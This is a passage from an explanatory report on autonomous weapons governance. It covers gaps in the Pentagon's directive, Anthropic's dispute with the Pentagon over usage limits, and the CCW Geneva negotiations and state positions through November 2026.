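The directive would bind the new Autonomous Warfare Command, but does not explicitly require it to submit weapons for senior review. The directive gives that duty to the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, and does not list the new command because it did not exist in 2023. If the command gains the planned "service-like authorities", the Pentagon should add it. The command will also often have to decide whether a software update is substantial enough to need a new review, since its purpose is to adapt drones quickly.

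### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, wanted a limit on autonomous weapons that the directive does not contain. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and on 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

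The government holds that the chain of command, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The June memorandum reflects the same concern and tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company then could not withdraw a model even if it had safety concerns.

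Anthropic argues that a company may refuse to sell its models for certain uses, and that the government punished it for saying so. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, saw the decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. This worry has some basis, because under the directive a fully autonomous weapon can be a "lawful use" once officials approve it.

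The dispute combines two issues: whether a supplier should have the right to negotiate contract terms that forbid certain uses of its model, and whether it should have the power to switch the model off during a mission. A contract can forbid a use without giving the supplier that power. Anthropic's argument is strongest on the first issue, and the government's security argument is strongest on the second.

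Anthropic sued, arguing that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. Its cases, brought under separate laws, concern how the government treated a supplier, not whether an AI model is fit to choose targets.

### Reviews and waivers that outsiders cannot see

The directive sets out which weapons need approval but does not list those that have received it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Officials still declined to do so after the directive was revised, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

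This silence could mean that nobody had submitted a weapon, that officials had approved one in secret, or that the armed services had classed every candidate as semi-autonomous or exempt. According to Just Security, the directive means that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. That may be true, but the text cannot establish it, because it lets officials approve such weapons without announcing the decision.

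The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". By law, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, report to it each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These notices and reports go to Congress, not to the public. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, the laws do not expressly require the Pentagon to report a decision that a weapon is exempt. A new air defence system could therefore enter service under the exception for saturation attacks without appearing among the approvals or waivers reported to Congress.

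## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The Pentagon's directive applies only to American weapons, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments discuss common rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed for the first time on a description of an autonomous weapon. In November they gave themselves two years to draw up an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

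Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, asked states in 2013 to suspend work on autonomous weapons, and the CCW's parties decided that November to discuss them. Informal meetings began in 2014. The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, and it started work the next year, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The group met three times in 2021 to look for recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, but states stayed divided over whether new rules were needed. In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because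 this left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, supporters and opponents of one could work on the same text.

### The draft of December 2025

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus. It defined a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counted if a person had set the target's parameters or if it destroyed only objects, so the definition could include an interceptor that hits only drones.

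The prohibitions mostly repeated existing law. States could not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, or aim any autonomous weapon at civilians. One prohibition, more specific to autonomy, ruled out using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Under this rule, a state might be able to use a Harpy over open sea but not over a town.

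The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed what states should do to ensure it:

- have a person assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
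- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures would have covered much of what went wrong or could go wrong in the earlier cases, but they were weaker than they look because the word "should" made them only recommendations. The fourth point also joined its safeguards with "and/or", so a Harpy that destroyed itself after an unsuccessful search would have met it, even though nobody could stop the Harpy's dive at a radar beside a clinic.

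### What the September report left out

Some of the most important changes came before the final session. The chair circulated a draft report on 7 July, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. By then the restriction to military objects had been removed. The Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked for it to be restored in a stricter form, limited to objects that are military by nature. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. After a weapon's users treat the bus as a target, it may become a civilian object again before the weapon strikes.

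The July draft also added a requirement that the weapons' functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, words that do not appear in the December version.

The last session began on 31 August. In den Bosch told delegates that their task was to agree on the elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations (2026)). On Friday 4 September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin (2026)) reported that it was uncertain whether there would be any agreement. That afternoon the chair suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a conference run past its deadline. The delegates adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday, but it is officially dated Friday.

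According to Human Rights Watch (2026), delegates removed the references to design and development, the mention of ethical considerations, and the new words about predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. A week later, the chair described the scope slightly more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict". Under either description, the change matters most for police and border forces, because human rights law governs them and humanitarian law usually does not.

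The chair presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the November conference. In the machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France names other missing elements, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a system can change its own mission parameters.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
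|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that "can" identify, select and engage a target | A system that "is capable of" doing so |
| Law that applies | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered | Removed |
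| System changes its own mission | Not without a person | Absent |
| Type of target | Military objects only | Removed by July |

The words "context-appropriate" seem to have disappeared. The chair, the United States and Turkey all spoke of "control and human judgment" without them, which is strong evidence but not proof, because speakers often shorten official phrases. The new word order also matters, because "human" in the speakers' phrase applies only to "judgment", and a government could argue that software limits can count as "control". During the last week, Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns.

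Italy told the same meeting that people exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If that reflects the adopted wording, setting the area and target type for a Harpy could count as control.

It is less clear whether the report kept the limits on duration, area and number of engagements. The chair said that it specifies how people exercise control and includes relevant measures, while Panama complained that it lacks practical guidance on applying control. Both can be right if only some of the measures survived. Neither speaker mentioned these limits, so their accounts do not show that the limits were kept.

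Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria said that "a few delegations" had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Neither said which government was behind each deletion. Both support a treaty, but Switzerland, which called the report a positive development, also regretted the loss of central elements.

The December draft was not binding and its best provisions were recommendations, so the legal loss was modest. The practical loss may be greater, because a delegation that wants a time limit on autonomous attacks in 2027 may have to argue for it again, and opponents can point out that states reached consensus on a report without one.

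### Capability decides, not purpose

Before the adoption, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had agreed the definition in paragraph 25 of the report. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. Whether a weapon is covered depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function.

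He also explained that people choose the target when they themselves select a specific group, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack, the weapon still falls within the definition. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, which may be one reason the United States praised the result.

No government has published how it would apply this reading to the weapons in the earlier cases, so the following results are inference.

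The Harpy is covered because it picks the individual radar itself, while a HARM fired at a chosen radar is not.

The definition also covers automatic air defence batteries. In ordinary usage, a Patriot battery is not autonomous while it waits for its crew to approve each shot. But if the test is what a weapon can do, the battery is an autonomous weapon in every mode, because the crew could switch it to automatic. The crew's approval would then help to satisfy the requirement for control, but would not take the battery outside the definition.

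The crew might reply that an incoming raid is a specific group of targets. That argument is reasonable if observers have identified the raid and the battery can fire only at those tracks. It is weaker if half of the tracks may be decoys and one may be an airliner, because the crew has then chosen a set of symbols without knowing what they stand for.

An unarmed decoy such as the Parodiya is not covered, because it does not engage targets. A Geran-2 that flies to coordinates a person entered is not covered either. But a swarm of decoys, scouts and armed drones that share what they detect, with software picking the targets, could count as a single weapon system if the report kept the phrase "functionally integrated combination". The decoys would then be components, and anyone assessing the system's effects would have to consider how the decoys influence which targets the software picks.

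Software updates make the test harder to apply. A camera-guided drone that follows a target chosen by its operator may need only new code to search for targets itself. If "capable" includes what a drone could do after an update, the definition covers a large share of modern drones. If it means capable as delivered, a government could avoid the definition by buying the drone without the code and adding it when war begins.

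Air defences are the obvious candidates for an exemption because many countries already have automatic ones. The December draft left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming any. The rejected proposals based on purpose could also have exempted air defences, because a government could have declared that a weapon built to stop missiles was defensive and therefore not covered. The question may return, and according to Turkey, the September definition is without prejudice to future understandings.

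The case for an exemption is much the same as the one for the Pentagon's exception for saturation attacks. But an exemption based on a weapon's purpose would also have covered the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003. It is better to include air defences in the rules and add provisions that suit them, such as a stricter requirement near airports. The danger is that negotiators will make the rules on control loose enough for a ship's last-ditch gun and then apply them to a drone searching a town.

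The chair's reading is not law. Courts may consult the negotiating record when a treaty's wording is unclear, but there is no treaty yet. For now, the statement is mainly something later negotiators can rely on or reopen.

### What the governments want

Russia says it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It holds that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that autonomy can reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep people in control. It wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Arkin makes a similar claim about reducing harm but, unlike Russia, supports a moratorium.

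The United States shares Russia's reluctance about a treaty but asks for more detailed work. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which retells an article in The Guardian, reports that Washington largely prefers to let states impose their own controls in line with humanitarian law. At the September meeting, the American delegate proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that Washington suggested a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

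A serious reason for going slowly is that delegates still disagree about when a software change requires a new legal review, and a vague treaty would not settle that. But Austria answered that "another deliberative mandate" would resolve nothing, and ten years of talks support that view. The American proposals would be more persuasive if they set a date by which the discussion had to produce rules.

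Turkey accepted the September report but recorded reservations that removed much of its force. In its view, the word "must" only reflects obligations a state already has, "control and human judgment" creates no new standard, and nobody needs to control a weapon directly at every moment. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its members to review new weapons, so it did not want the report to impose that duty indirectly. It also did not want its industry to have to share source code or training data.

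China supports developing rules within the CCW, but only by consensus. Its 2018 position paper described the weapons of concern as ones that nobody can stop once they are active and that can expand their own abilities. That description would fit almost no weapon in use. India warned against stigmatising the technology and asked for time to compare how states apply the agreed elements.

Britain welcomed the report and a new mandate, but did not join the 50 states, including France and Germany, that called on 22 October for negotiations. The Irish-led group wanted the experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol, the CCW's term for an agreement on a particular type of weapon. The experts had met for only 30 days in the previous three years. France favours banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but said in September that it would accept a weaker mandate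 if consensus required it.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed hardest, seeking a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Austria argues that without a treaty, separate national interpretations will undermine the law. That worry is well founded, since Turkey and Austria accepted the same report but disagree on what it requires.

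Ukraine did not block the September report or the November decision. Its interests probably conflict. Software that lets a drone finish an attack despite jamming helps a country short of soldiers, but Russian drones that choose their own targets threaten Ukrainian cities more than almost any others. A rule that exempted interceptors and restricted attacks in towns would suit Ukraine well.

The Red Cross considered the July draft good enough to start negotiations, but wanted to add its proposed ban on weapons that target people. It argued that such weapons would endanger civilians and surrendering soldiers, and that police forces and armed groups would eventually acquire them. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for a similar ban, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch agreed,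 and were ready to accept the weakened September text as a starting point.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, the first day of the Review Conference. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of his information comes from corridor talk because much of the bargaining was private, but his sequence of drafts is specific enough to be useful.

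Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The new rules would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

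On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Nobody seemed sure what this was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The majority then made a series of concessions. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding elements. Around two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed from the text by half past three.

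The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to NPR, they have two years to do so, and the rules could be binding or optional.

Some newspapers described the decision as a collapse and others as an opening. The New Indian Express ran an AFP report under the more hopeful headline, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). That view has some merit, because "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN's convention on cybercrime. The loss of the terms "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" did more damage, because opponents no longer have to explain why the result should lack them.

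Consensus remains the larger obstacle. If each of 128 parties had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance of all of them accepting it would be only 28 per cent. Real governments do not decide independently, and most dislike being the only one to object, but two have already said openly that they do not want binding rules. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026), which studies the talks using a new dataset and text analysis, finds that opposition from great powers and the coalitions weaker states form in response hinder the gradual exchange of concessions that consensus is supposed to encourage. The November drafts are only partly consistent with this finding, since the majority conceded a great deal but the two sides still did not reach a compromise.

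### How many states want a treaty?

Reports give very different figures because they count different things.

| States | What they supported | Where the figure comes from |
|---:|---|---|
| 50 | The Irish-led call of 22 October 2026 | Bot Mutiny |
| 76 | Moving to negotiations, as of September | Human Rights Watch |
| 98 | Negotiations, at the November conference | Positions taken there |
| Over 100 | A new law on autonomous weapons | Bot Mutiny |
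| 130 | A legally binding instrument, in any forum | Edwards, citing Stop Killer Robots |
| 163 | A resolution on autonomous weapons | Vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee |

Of the 76 states, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its members, which is the most relevant figure for the September talks. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66, so support was still growing. A year earlier, 42 states had declared a "need for urgent action" (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*).

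The 163 votes show that nearly every government is willing to discuss the subject at the UN, but not that all 163 would sign a treaty, since a General Assembly resolution does not oblige them to. Support also extends beyond the 50 signatures. Campaigners told Edwards that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, but the Geneva talks decide by consensus, so a single state can block one.

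### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares had already suggested in *The Machines Aren't Waiting* that the CCW was probably no longer useful, though the group found little certainty in the alternatives either.

Panama mentioned Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call for a conference on a new protocol. This would stop a single state from blocking the start of negotiations, but the conference would probably still be expected to adopt the protocol by consensus.

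The General Assembly can decide by majority. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and asked the Secretary-General for a report. A second resolution passed by 166 to 3 a year later and led to consultations in New York. The Secretary-General's report described the Assembly as the most inclusive body and encouraged it to take up the issue alongside the existing talks, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*. The Arms Trade Treaty is a useful precedent. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days.

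Supporters could also negotiate on their own, as others did when the CCW failed to ban landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions a decade later.

Such a treaty could be worthwhile even if neither Russia nor the United States joined. Its members could refuse to make, buy, finance or transfer the banned weapons, or to take part in joint operations that used them. The landmine treaty put pressure even on governments outside it. A smaller group could also write the clear limits on time, area and targets that 128 states could not agree on.

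Opponents of moving the talks argue that the resulting treaty would bind few of the governments that build and use these weapons. South Africa wants a binding agreement but warned against the move for this reason, and South Korea and India also fear competing sets of rules. Sceptics can also point to the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. A country that expects several hundred drones a night may not keep a promise to approve each shot if its enemy has not made the same promise.

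The value of an agreement without the main military powers probably depends on the weapon. A ban on machines that hunt people would still be useful, because it would help to keep such weapons from police forces and smaller armies, and few states would have to dismantle anything. A strict rule for air defences would be hard to sustain without those powers, because its members would bear the extra risk in the kind of attack that decoys are meant to create. Weapons such as the Harpy fall in between, since a limit on where and how long they may search would still leave them useful over the sea or against a known missile site.

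States agree more readily to voluntary promises. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states promise legal reviews, training, testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. Russia and China have not endorsed the declaration, and it has no means of enforcement. But it covers design and development, which the September report no longer mentions.

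Even voluntary texts have become harder to agree on. The United States and China declined to sign a statement on military AI at a summit in Spain, BTW Media reports. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would accept restraint if others did but fears being the only one to do so. The comparison fits attack drones better than air defences. A state that automates the defence of its own power stations benefits whether or not its rivals do the same, and does not directly threaten them.

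In June 2026 governments held their first informal UN exchanges on all military uses of AI. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes these exchanges as a possible route to a single permanent forum, though not an easy one. A broader forum could cover software that recommends targets to people, which the definition of an autonomous weapon excludes. It could also give reluctant governments another place to talk without negotiating.

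The United States and China have begun to discuss the subject directly. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. It would in any case be easy to satisfy, since people were also involved when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.
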